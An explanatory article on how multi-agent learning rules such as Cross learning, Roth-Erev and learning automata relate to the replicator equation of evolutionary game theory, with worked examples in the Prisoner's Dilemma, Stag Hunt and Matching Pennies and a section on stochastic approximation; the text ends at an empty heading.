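# How evolutionary dynamics correspond to multi-agent learning algorithms

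## Games, learners and the replicator equation

Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that improve by trial and error in a shared environment, where what one agent earns depends on what the others do. Evolutionary game theory, which has roots in biology and economics, studies populations in which types with higher payoffs spread at the expense of types with lower ones. The two subjects share equations. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proved that a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which rewarded actions become more likely, turns into the replicator dynamics, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, in a continuous-time limit. The learning rule in that model is now usually called Cross learning. Researchers have since derived related equations for other learning rules and for games whose state changes as the agents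 act. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) summarises this work.

These equations are useful in practice because a learning run is noisy and hard to interpret, while an equation in two variables can be plotted in one picture. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, a survey by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), argues that such equations let researchers compare algorithms on the same basis, tune their parameters and choose a learner for a given problem.

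### Three games

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. All players choose their actions at once and receive their payoffs, and then the game ends. The players learn by playing the same game together repeatedly. An agent's policy, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, gives the probability that it picks each of its actions.

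Three two-player games with two actions each cover most of what can happen. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| Game | Actions | First against first | First against second | Second against first | Second against second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate, defect | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | stag, hare | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Matching Pennies | heads, tails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

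In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, both players face the same choices and payoffs. In Matching Pennies, the column player receives 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match, the reverse of the row player's payoffs.

The row player picks its first action with probability x, and the column player picks its first action with probability y. Each player's expected payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a Prisoner's Dilemma with x = 0.5 and y = 0.25, where the first action is to cooperate. Both players cooperate with probability 0.125, only the row player cooperates with probability 0.375, only the column player cooperates with probability 0.125, and both defect with probability 0.375. The row player therefore expects 0.125·3 + 0.375·0 + 0.125·5 +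 0.375·1 = 1.375, while the column player, who defects more often, expects 2.625.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The Stag Hunt has three equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 2/3. The third is an equilibrium because, if the opponent hunts stag with probability y, hunting stag gives an expected payoff of 4y + 1(1 − y) = 1 + 3y, while hunting hare always gives 3. The two are equal when y = 2/3, so neither player can gain by changing policy. Matching Pennies has a single equilibrium, in which both players randomise evenly.

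Biologists use a stricter condition. A policy is evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone uses it, any sufficiently small group of invaders with a different policy earns less and dies out. Defection, pure stag and pure hare are all evolutionarily stable, but the 2/3 mixture is not, because a few extra stag hunters are enough to make stag earn more than hare.

### Why each agent has a moving target

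An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment and runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm. This is sound if the others keep their policies fixed. The learner then faces a bandit problem, in which it must find the best of a few options with unknown average rewards. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this by holding the column player's policy fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating and defecting earn the row player 3 and 5 against a cooperator, and 0 and 1 against a defector, so defecting is better in both cases. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare earn 4 and 3 against a stag hunter, but 1 and 3 against a hare hunter, so the best option depends on what the other player does.

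When both players learn at once, each agent's adjustments keep changing the problem that the other is trying to solve throughout training. Tuyls and Nowé (2005), in *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that this violates the Markov property, the requirement that the present state contain everything relevant to what happens next. The usual convergence proofs for single-agent reinforcement learning depend on this property, so they no longer apply when rewards depend on other agents who are also learning. Independent learners often perform well anyway, as Bloembergen and colleagues note, but there is no general guarantee that they will.

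According to the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this disturbance comes from the structured learning of the other agents, so an agent cannot simply average it away like ordinary noise. The same structure also makes the learning process possible to analyze. If each agent's expected change depends only on the current policies, then the policies together form a dynamical system, and one can study how it evolves.

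### The replicator equation

Biology supplied the equation first. Consider a very large population of several types whose members meet at random and play a symmetric game. Let xᵢ be the share of type i, fᵢ(x) the expected payoff of that type against a random member of the population, and f̄(x) the average payoff over the whole population. The one-population replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [fᵢ(x) − f̄(x)].

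The bracket is the type's advantage over the average. A type with an above-average payoff grows, and one with a below-average payoff shrinks, even if its payoff is high in absolute terms. The factor xᵢ is there because twice as many members produce twice as many offspring. It also keeps a type with a share of zero at zero, since the equation contains no mutation. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983 (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*).

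Matching Pennies does not fit this form, because its two players have different roles. Two players need two populations, with each individual meeting members of the other one. If A holds the row player's payoffs and B the column player's, the equations become

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy].

Here x and y are the lists of shares for the row and column populations. (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff to row action i against the current column population, and xᵀAy is the average payoff across the whole row population. The second line is the equivalent equation for the column population. Each population's growth rates depend on the make-up of the other, which is the biological version of the moving-target problem.

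With two actions the system becomes much simpler. Let x again be the share of the first action alone, and let u₁ and u₂ be the expected payoffs of the two actions. The average is x·u₁ + (1 − x)·u₂, so the first action's advantage over the average is (1 − x)(u₁ − u₂), and therefore

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · g, where g = u₁ − u₂.

The payoff gap g is the expected payoff of the first action minus that of the second, given the opponent's current policy. Its sign determines whether x rises or falls, while the factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed. For a given gap, x changes fastest at 1/2 and slows to zero as it approaches 0 or 1, so an action that has almost disappeared recovers slowly even when it has become the better one. Equivalently, the log-odds of the first action, ln[x/(1 − x)], change at rate g, which is often easier to use.

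For the row player the gaps are:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: g = 3y − (1 + 4y) = −(1 + y)
- Stag Hunt: g = (1 + 3y) − 3 = 3y − 2
- Matching Pennies: g = y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1

In the first two games, the column player's gap has the same form as the row player's, with x in place of y. In Matching Pennies it is 1 − 2x. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change that player's gap, and multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the speed of the dynamics. Garrido-Merchán, for instance, writes Matching Pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, which doubles the gap and produces the same paths at twice the speed.

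### Where the three games flow

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gap lies between −1 and −2 everywhere, so cooperation declines from every starting point at which some defection exists. At x = 0.5 and y = 0.25, the row player's gap is −1.25 and its cooperation falls at a rate of 0.5 · 0.5 · 1.25 = 0.3125. The log-odds of cooperation drop by at least one per unit of time, so even a player who cooperates with probability 0.99 falls below one half within about 4.6 units. All these paths end in mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is also a rest point, because a population without defectors cannot produce any, but even the smallest share of defectors is enough to end it.

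In the Stag Hunt, play can settle on both players hunting stag or both hunting hare. In a single population, the share x hunting stag changes at rate x(1 − x)(3x − 2), so stag takes over from any share above 2/3 and hare from any share below it. The mixed equilibrium at x = 2/3 repels all nearby states. With two populations, or two agents, the state is a point (x, y) in a square, and some paths approach the mixed equilibrium while others leave it. The curve x + y = x² + xy + y² separates the starting points that lead to stag from those that lead to hare. It runs through (2/3, 2/3) and connects the two corners where one side hunts stag and the other hunts hare. If one agent starts by hunting stag with probability 0.9, the pair ends at stag only if the other starts above roughly 0.35. About 26 percent of the square's area leads to stag and 74 percent to hare, even though both players get a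 higher payoff when both hunt stag.

In Matching Pennies, the players' policies cycle without settling. When the row player favours heads, the column player, who wants a mismatch, moves towards tails. Once the column player mostly plays tails, the row player moves towards tails too, the column player turns back to heads, and the cycle continues. Differentiating the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) shows that it stays constant, so each path is a closed loop around the equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2). A path that starts at (0.8, 0.5) passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before it returns. Over a full loop, the policies average to the equilibrium. The row player's log-odds return to their starting value, so its payoff gap must average zero, which makes the time-average of y exactly 1/2. The same argument for the column player gives 1/2 for x.

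Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, beyond these examples, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. They also show that in the two-population equations, a point attracts all nearby paths exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse. Strict equilibria never involve randomising, so two agents who follow the replicator equations cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium from all nearby policies. In games like Matching Pennies, where every equilibrium is mixed, no point attracts all nearby paths.

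### Populations and agents

In these equations, x can be either a share of a population or the probability with which one agent picks an action. In the second case, the equation describes that agent changing its policy as it plays. Bloembergen and colleagues set out how the evolutionary terms translate into learning terms. The last column below shows where each pair of terms appears in the equations above.

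| Biological term | Learning term | Place in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| population | agent | one side of the game |
| type | action | the index i |
| shares of the types | policy | the list x |
| fitness | reward | the payoff, with expected value (Ay)ᵢ |

The row that pairs an agent with a population causes the most confusion. Two learning agents correspond to two whole populations, and a single animal has no counterpart in learning except perhaps one sampled action. If two agents play a symmetric game and start with identical policies, their policies stay identical under their equations, and both follow the one-population equation.

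The two readings differ in where the averages come from. In a large population, thousands of encounters take place at once, so each type earns close to its expected payoff at every moment. A learning agent takes one action at a time and sees one reward, so it can only approximate these averages over time, by making many small updates while its policy hardly changes. Whether a given learning rule does this has to be worked out mathematically for that rule and doesn't follow from the dictionary.

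### What "correspondence" can mean

Statements that a learning rule "corresponds to" the replicator dynamics can make claims of quite different strength.

*Equal expected motion* means that the change in policy over a single step, averaged over the randomness in actions and rewards, is proportional to the right-hand side of the replicator equation. An individual step may be very different from this average. For example, if two agents in the Stag Hunt both hunt stag with probability exactly 2/3, their payoff gaps are zero and so is their expected motion. But a rule like Cross learning, which shifts the policy after every positive reward, moves both agents off the equilibrium in the first round.

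*Equal paths in a limit* is a claim about whole trajectories. As the step size (how far one experience moves the policy) shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows to compensate, the learner's random path approaches the solution of the differential equation. The result for Cross learning has this form, and Garrido-Merchán states it with the qualification that the convergence holds over any fixed, finite stretch of time. The two stag hunters will therefore stay close to 2/3 for any length of time fixed in advance, if the step size is small enough. They may still leave afterwards, and probably will, because the equilibrium repels.

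A shared limit does not guarantee *equal long-run outcomes*, the claim people usually want, which is that the learner ends up where the equation does. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three models that all reduce to the replicator dynamics as the time step goes to zero: competing genotypes, agents who imitate agents with higher payoffs, and exponential weights, an algorithm from the theory of regret (the payoff lost by not having played the best single action throughout). The paper tests them in a two-action congestion game, where an action's payoff falls as more agents choose it and the replicator dynamics always converge to equilibrium. The genotype model also converges at every step size. With large steps, imitation converges for some positions of the equilibrium and becomes unstable or chaotic for others. Exponential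 weights becomes chaotic in almost every case once the step size passes a threshold, in the strict sense that there are uncountably many starting points from which any two trajectories come arbitrarily close and move apart again infinitely often.

Those failures need large steps, but small steps can also fail, as they do in Matching Pennies. Suppose a deterministic rule moves both policies by the step size times the right-hand side of the replicator equations. Its expected motion is exactly right, and over any fixed stretch of time its path approaches the closed loop as the step size shrinks. But each step follows a tangent to the curved loop, so it lands slightly outside. From (0.8, 0.5) with a step size of 0.1, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) falls from 0.04 to 0.03996, and it falls again at every later step. The policies spiral outwards to the edge of the square, and a smaller step size only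 slows them down.

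## Cross learning and its replicator limit

The economist John Cross published his learning rule in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (1973). Börgers and Sarin place their model in the tradition of the stochastic learning theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s.

A Cross learner stores nothing except its policy. It picks an action at random according to that policy, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and updates as follows:

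- the probability of the action it played rises from xᵢ to xᵢ + r(1 − xᵢ);
- the probability of every other action falls from xⱼ to xⱼ − r·xⱼ.

The other actions all lose the same fraction r of their probability, and the played action gains what they lose, so the total stays at 1. Ianni (2012) points out in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement* that the new policy can also be written as a weighted average of the old policy, with weight 1 − r, and the policy of always playing the latest action, with weight r. A reward above 1 would make 1 − r negative, so payoffs need rescaling first. Dividing by 5 is enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma and dividing by 4 is enough for the Stag Hunt, while Matching Pennies already has payoffs of 0 and 1.

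The agent doesn't need to know the payoff table or the opponent's action. It also doesn't compare rewards to a baseline, so any positive payoff, however small, makes the action that earned it more likely.

### The expected change in one round

Let uᵢ be the expected reward of action i against the opponent's current policy. With probability xᵢ the agent plays action i, whose probability then rises by uᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it plays some other action j, and action i loses uⱼxᵢ on average. Adding up the cases gives

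E[Δxᵢ] = xᵢuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼuⱼxᵢ

= xᵢ [uᵢ − xᵢuᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼuⱼ]

= xᵢ [uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ].

The second line factors out xᵢ. The third moves xᵢuᵢ into the sum, which then covers all actions and equals the policy's average reward. In a two-player game uᵢ is (Ay)ᵢ, so this is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. The derivation assumes that the agents randomise independently, so the opponent's behaviour in a round doesn't depend on which action the learner picks.

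Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs divided by 5 and both agents cooperating half the time. Four outcomes are equally likely.

| Row player, column player | Row player's reward | Row player's new probability of cooperating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| cooperate, defect | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| defect, cooperate | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| defect, defect | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

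The changes average −0.075, which matches the formula. Cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting earns 0.6, so the mean is 0.45, and 0.5 · (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.075.

The table also shows that the original rule makes such large changes that a single round of successful defection permanently removes cooperation from the row player's policy. Analyses therefore multiply every change by a small step size α, which also scales the expected change by α.

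### What Börgers and Sarin proved

If each round counts as α units of time, T units contain T/α rounds. For any fixed starting policies, time T and margin of error, the probability that the learners' policies at time T lie within that margin of the replicator solution tends to one as α tends to zero. As in Garrido-Merchán's version, the guarantee does not extend beyond T.

The Prisoner's Dilemma example shows why the randomness disappears. In the first round, the random part of the change has a standard deviation of about 0.29α, nearly four times the expected change of 0.075α. But over 1,000 rounds with α = 0.001, the expected changes add up to a fall of about 0.07 in each agent's probability of cooperating, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave a typical deviation of about 0.01.

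Bloembergen and colleagues tested the match by simulating pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Matching Pennies. They started each game from several policies and drew the resulting paths over the replicator flow. The paths follow the flow closely in all three games. However, learning is slow at this step size. A small loop around the equilibrium of Matching Pennies takes about 12.6 units of time, or about 12,600 rounds.

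The theorem concerns individual agents in fixed roles. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) studies a large population in which every member is a Cross learner with its own policy. The population's state is a distribution of policies, which follows a partial differential equation. If all members start with the same policy, their policies change together, and the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation. If instead half of a Stag Hunt population always hunts stag and half always hunts hare, no policy ever changes, because no member tries its other action.

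### Why selection appears

On average, Cross's rule raises the probability of actions that earn more than the average reward, even though it never directly compares one action with another. This happens because the probabilities must sum to 1. Each reward earned by another action reduces the probability of action i in proportion to xᵢ, and action i's own rewards increase its probability by less as xᵢ approaches 1. Together, these two effects account for the average reward in the formula.

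The factor xᵢ in front appears because an agent can reinforce an action only when it plays it. A rare action therefore has few chances to grow, just as a rare type in a population has few offspring. If a partner always hunts stag, a learner who hunts stag with probability 0.5 raises that probability by 0.0625α per round on average. At a probability of 0.01, the average increase is 0.0025α, about 25 times smaller, although the payoff advantage of hunting stag is the same.

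It also matters that each change in Cross learning is proportional to the reward, because the average of many noisy updates then equals the update at the average reward. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) presents learners that follow other evolutionary equations, including the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which lack this property. Under these dynamics, an action gains in proportion to its advantage over the average reward, with negative advantages counted as zero. If an action earns 1 or 0 with equal chance and the average is 0.5, its true advantage is zero, but a learner that applied the formula to single rewards would record advantages of 0.5 and 0, for a spurious mean of 0.25. Cross learning needs no memory of past rewards to reach its replicator limit, whereas the paper's learners average a buffer of recent rewards before each update.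 Their convergence proof requires the buffer to become long while the policy still changes very little over its length.

### Learning automata and penalties

Cross's rule also belongs to a family that engineers call learning automata. Work on them began with Tsetlin in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and Narendra and Thathachar introduced the name in 1974. An automaton holds a list of action probabilities and adjusts it after each response from the environment. The general linear scheme, as Tuyls and Nowé set it out, has a reward parameter a and a penalty parameter b. If a reward of r counts as a success of size r and a failure of size 1 − r, the played action changes by

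a·r(1 − xᵢ) − b(1 − r)xᵢ.

When b = 0, the scheme is linear reward-inaction, in which failure leaves the action probabilities unchanged. This is Cross learning with step size a, so the same replicator limit applies.

Penalties change the outcome. When a = b in a two-action game, averaging over the cases as before gives an expected change of

a[(1 − u₂)(1 − x) − (1 − u₁)x].

An action whose probability has fallen to zero now regains some probability whenever the other action fails, which can't happen under the replicator equation. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time in the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma, the expected failures are 0.7 for cooperating and 0.4 for defecting. The expected change is zero at x = 0.4/1.1, so the agent keeps cooperating about 36 percent of the time, although defecting always gives a higher payoff.

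### Roth-Erev learning

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a related rule in the 1990s to explain how people behave in laboratory games. Each action has a positive score, its propensity qᵢ, and the agent plays action i with probability qᵢ/Q, where Q is the sum of the propensities. After earning r, the agent adds r to the propensity of the action it played. Ianni describes this as an urn from which the agent draws a coloured ball to choose an action, then puts it back and adds r balls of the same colour.

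In terms of probabilities, this is Cross's update with r/(Q + r) in place of r. Payoffs no longer need an upper limit of 1, and the same payoff moves the policy less as experience accumulates. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, give the expected change as

xᵢ[uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ]/Q,

plus an error of order 1/Q². With the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, both agents cooperating half the time and Q = 100, the formula gives −0.00375. The exact average over the four outcomes is −0.0035.

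Learning moves in the same direction as the replicator equation but at a different speed. When both agents mostly defect for a payoff of 1, Q grows by about one per round and the propensity to cooperate hardly grows, so the probability of cooperating falls roughly as 1/n after n rounds. With a constant step size, it would fall exponentially. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged but slows the decline to about 1/√n.

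Each agent's step size depends on its own earnings. Once Q grows in line with the current average payoff, the equation becomes the adjusted or Maynard Smith replicator equation, which divides each agent's motion by that agent's average payoff. The two versions have the same rest points, but their paths can differ. In Matching Pennies, with 1 added to every payoff because the theory requires positive payoffs, the ordinary equations keep the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant. Under the adjusted equations, the product rises except at moments when one of the policies is exactly even, so the loops become inward spirals. This fits a theorem by Alan Beggs, reported by Hopkins and Posch, that Roth-Erev learners play a Nash equilibrium in the limit in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

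Shrinking steps also protect the learner from settling on a poor action too early. Hopkins and Posch proved that, from positive starting propensities, the process has zero probability of converging to a rest point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. With shrinking steps, an agent that keeps playing an inferior action tries the alternative in round n with a probability that falls roughly as 1/n. The sum of 1/n is infinite, so the agent keeps trying the alternative. Cross learning with a constant step size has no such guarantee, because the probability falls geometrically, its sum is finite, and the agent may never try the alternative again.

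Small differences in the step size can change the long-run outcome. In a variant by the economist Brian Arthur, the agent rescales its propensities so that they total Cn after n rounds. Hopkins and Posch consider a game in which each player's better action always gives a payoff of 2 and the other always gives 1. If C is below 1, there is a positive chance that at least one of Arthur's learners ends up always playing the inferior action, even though their expected motion also follows the replicator equation with a step of order 1/n.

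Ianni showed a stronger result near a strict equilibrium. If Roth-Erev learners come close enough to the equilibrium after sufficiently many rounds, the probability that they track the replicator path from then on and converge to it can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

The connection extends to learners that look quite different. *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) compares reinforcement learning with stochastic fictitious play, in which agents estimate how often the opponent plays each action and choose a noisy best response. It shows that the expected motion of stochastic fictitious play, and of reinforcement learning with some experimentation, can be written as a perturbed replicator equation.

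### Rewards judged against an aspiration

People may be disappointed by a positive payoff if they had come to expect more. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspiration* (2000), Börgers and Sarin model this with a standard for judging payoffs that changes with experience.

A simple two-action version shows what an aspiration does to the mathematics. Let A be the aspiration. If the reward exceeds A, the agent applies Cross's rule with r − A in place of r. If the reward falls short, the played action loses the fraction A − r of its probability to the other action. The expected change is then

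E[Δx] = x(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂) + (1 − 2x)·D,

where D is the average amount by which rewards fall short of A, with rewards above A counting as zero. The replicator term survives, but disappointment adds a pull towards playing both actions equally often. If no reward is ever below A, then D is zero and only the replicator term remains. Cross learning is the case A = 0.

Börgers and Sarin found a similar split in an earlier working-paper version of their 1997 article. They gave conditions under which their learning model has the replicator equation as its limit. Outside those conditions, a second effect, which they called probability matching, is added to the replicator term. The name usually refers to choosing actions in proportion to how often they succeed, even though always choosing the best one would succeed more often.

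A moving aspiration can even reverse the prediction for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that two agents start with the same policy and that each one's aspiration stays equal to its current average payoff. With payoffs divided by 5, the expected change in cooperation is

x(1 − x)(0.6 − 2x + 0.4x²),

which is positive when x is small. Occasional cooperation by the opponent lifts the average payoff slightly above 0.2, the reward for mutual defection, so the usual outcome becomes a mild disappointment and defection loses probability. Cooperation rises until each agent cooperates about 32 percent of the time, whereas two Cross learners following the replicator equation from the same start would approach mutual defection.

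## From random updates to differential equations

The replicator limit of Cross learning is one case of a general theory, stochastic approximation, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro founded in 1951. The theory covers rules of the form

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + αₙ [F(xₙ) + ξₙ₊₁].

Here xₙ lists everything the agents have learned by round n, such as both policies, and αₙ is the step size. F(xₙ) is the expected change before scaling by the step size, and the noise ξₙ₊₁ is the actual change minus the expected change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example for Cross learning, the expected change was −0.075, so the noise in the four outcomes was +0.375, +0.075, −0.425 and −0.025, which averages to zero.

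The equation dx/dt = F(x) describes the rule's mean dynamics. For Cross learning, F is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. Any change can be split into its mean and a remainder, so the assumption is that the mean depends only on the current xₙ and not on how the agents reached it.

### Constant steps over a fixed time span

With a constant step size α, the expected changes over T units of time, or T/α rounds, add up to order T. The noise terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If each has standard deviation σ, the total variance is (T/α)·α²σ² = ασ²T, and the typical deviation is σ√(αT). Halving this deviation requires a step size one quarter as large, and so four times as many rounds for the same time span.

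A deviation can also grow, because a learner that has strayed from the solution follows the drift at its own state instead of the drift at the solution's state. In the worst case this multiplies the error by e^(LT), where L measures how sharply F varies with the state. The usual error estimate is therefore √α times a constant that may grow exponentially with T.

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, give a precise version for populations of N individuals who revise their actions one at a time, so that each revision moves a share by 1/N. For large enough N, the probability that any share strays by ε or more from the solution at any moment up to time T is at most

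2m·exp(−ε²cN),

where m is the number of independent shares and c is a constant for the given game and time span. Because ε² and N appear as a product, quadrupling the population halves the deviation at the same level of probability, which is the square-root scaling again.

The exponential factor matters near unstable equilibria. Suppose two Cross learners in the Stag Hunt, with payoffs divided by 4, start at the mixed equilibrium of 2/3. The first rounds push them away from it by an amount of order √α, and the part of the deviation that both agents share then grows like e^(t/6). This part becomes large after roughly 3·ln(1/α) units of time, which is about 21 units for α = 0.001 and 28 for α = 0.0001, so a step size ten times smaller keeps the agents near the equilibrium for only about seven more units.

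### Why the order of limits matters

In Matching Pennies, we can calculate exactly how Cross learning departs from the replicator equations, which keep the product H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant. Suppose two Cross learners play with step size α. The loser earns 0 and doesn't update, so only the winner's policy changes in each round. If both play heads, for example, 1 − x is multiplied by 1 − α, so x grows to x + α(1 − x). For each outcome, the table gives the new value of H multiplied by the outcome's probability, which is that outcome's contribution to the expected new value of H.

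| Row player, column player | Contribution, divided by H(1 − α) |
|---|---|
| heads, heads | xy + α(1 − x)y |
| tails, tails | (1 − x)(1 − y) + αx(1 − y) |
| heads, tails | x(1 − y) + αxy |
| tails, heads | (1 − x)y + α(1 − x)(1 − y) |

The terms without α add up to 1, and so do the terms that α multiplies. The expected new value is therefore H(1 − α)(1 + α) = H(1 − α²), wherever the agents are in the square. After T units of time, the expected product is

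H₀(1 − α²)^(T/α) ≈ H₀e^(−αT).

The expected product tends to H₀ as α goes to zero with T fixed, and the learners cycle on their original loop. If α is fixed and T goes to infinity, the product tends to zero and the learners end up at the edge of the square. Both limits are correct, but a real training run has a fixed step size, so only the second describes its long-run behavior. With α = 0.001, the expected product halves about every 693,000 rounds.

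The noise has no preferred direction, but it increases the distance from the centre on average because a sideways step from a circle lands outside it in either direction. Near the equilibrium, the squared distance rises by an average of α²/4 per round. Learners who start at the equilibrium with α = 0.001 are typically about 0.1 away after 40,000 rounds, which is roughly the time three small loops take. From (0.8, 0.5) with a step size of 0.1, their expected loss of H in one round is about eleven times that of the deterministic rule that follows the tangent.

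Behavior at the edge depends on the loser's payoff. If losing earns a small positive reward, each round reinforces both of the actions played. Adding a constant to every payoff and rescaling can ensure this without changing the replicator paths. From any state, the chance that the agents repeat one pair of actions forever is then at least some fixed positive number. With probability one, they eventually do so, and their policies converge to that pair. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner's policy stays the same once a probability reaches 0 or 1.

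With a losing payoff of exactly 0, absorption isn't final. At a corner of the square, the loser's policy barely changes, so the loser keeps a small probability of trying its other action and eventually does. The agents then move to the next corner, where the wait is typically far longer. They would look stuck in a simulation of any practical length.

Learners can also converge to an outcome that the equation rules out. Suppose two Cross learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs divided by 5, and both start by cooperating with probability 0.99. The replicator equation leads to mutual defection. But each round of mutual cooperation multiplies both agents' probability of defecting by 1 − 0.6α, so it is possible that neither ever defects. The probability of this is about 72 percent for α = 0.1, 3.5 percent for α = 0.01 and 3 in a quadrillion for α = 0.001.

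Benaïm and Weibull prove a similar result for finite populations. Their result assumes that individuals can only copy actions still in use, and that any action used by some but not all members of a population can lose a user. Then, with probability one, each population eventually settles on a single action forever. This holds for every game and every population size N. But they also show that the process stays near an attractor, a set that draws in all nearby paths, for a time that grows exponentially with N. They conclude that an eventual departure may matter little in practice when the population is large.

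How long the equation stays accurate therefore depends on the type of stability. The time before the learning process strays far from the equation's solution grows like ln(1/α) at an unstable equilibrium such as the mixed equilibrium of Stag Hunt, like 1/α on the neutral loops of Matching Pennies, and exponentially in 1/α near an attractor.

One remedy is to change the drift so that the equilibrium becomes an attractor. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, add a term M(cᵢ − xᵢ) to Cross learning, which pulls each probability towards a fixed value cᵢ. They prove that in zero-sum games, among others, the learners keep returning to any neighbourhood of the new equilibrium, even with a constant step size. In Matching Pennies with cᵢ = 1/2, M = 0.05 and α = 0.001, the pull and the noise balance at a typical distance of about 0.05 from even play. But the added term biases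 play in other games. With the same M and cᵢ, agents in the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma keep cooperating about 10 percent of the time.

### Shrinking steps and chain recurrence

Noise can also vanish within a single run if the step size shrinks. The Robbins-Monro conditions require

Σαₙ = ∞ and Σαₙ² < ∞.

The first condition makes the steps add up to an unlimited amount of time in the differential equation. Steps of 1/n² violate it because they add up to only about 1.64 units, so the learner may stall anywhere. The second condition keeps the total variance of the noise finite, so the noise remaining after round n tends to zero as n grows. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions, while steps of 1/√n violate the second.

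The main theorem for this regime describes the learner's limit set, the states that it keeps returning arbitrarily close to, however long it runs. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) presents the theorem, which grew out of Benaïm's work with Morris Hirsch. If the drift is smooth, the noise and the state are bounded, and the step sizes meet the Robbins-Monro conditions, then with probability one the limit set is internally chain transitive for the mean dynamics.

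*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes chains as arbitrarily long pieces of orbits, or solutions of the equation, broken by arbitrarily small jumps. A state is chain recurrent if such chains can return to it, however long the pieces and however small the jumps must be. A set is internally chain transitive if such chains connect any two of its states without leaving the set. Chains appear because a learner late in its run has almost no noise left within any fixed stretch of time. It closely follows the solution that starts from its current state, then the solution from its state at the end of that stretch, and the small errors between them are the jumps. Ianni reports that Laslier and colleagues used Benaïm's results in 2001 to show that a reinforcement learning process tracks the replicator equation in this way.

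The theorem narrows down the possible outcomes much more in some games than in others:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the four corners are chain recurrent, so Cross learners with suitably shrinking steps must converge to one of them. Showing that they avoid the unstable corners takes a separate argument, such as the one that Hopkins and Posch gave for Roth-Erev learning.
- In the Stag Hunt, the candidates are the four corners and the mixed equilibrium.
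- In Matching Pennies, every state is chain recurrent, because tiny jumps lead from each loop to its neighbours. The theorem allows the learners to settle on one loop, but it also allows them to wander between loops forever.

The ranking method alpha-Rank uses a related idea, Markov-Conley chains, to describe long-run behaviour among a finite set of agents.

For Matching Pennies, the formula for H gives a more precise answer. With changing steps, the expected value of H is H₀ multiplied by (1 − αₙ²) for each round. If Σαₙ² is finite, this expected value stays above zero and H converges to a random value, so there is a positive chance that the agents keep cycling on a loop inside the square. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the expected value falls to exactly half its starting value. With steps of 1/√n, it falls to zero, as it does with a constant step size.

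Shrinking steps make learning very slow. When αₙ = 1/n, n rounds cover only about ln n units of time. A small loop in Matching Pennies takes 12.6 units, so each additional loop multiplies the total number of rounds by about 290,000. A constant step size avoids this delay but brings back the order-of-limits problem.

### Fast and slow learners

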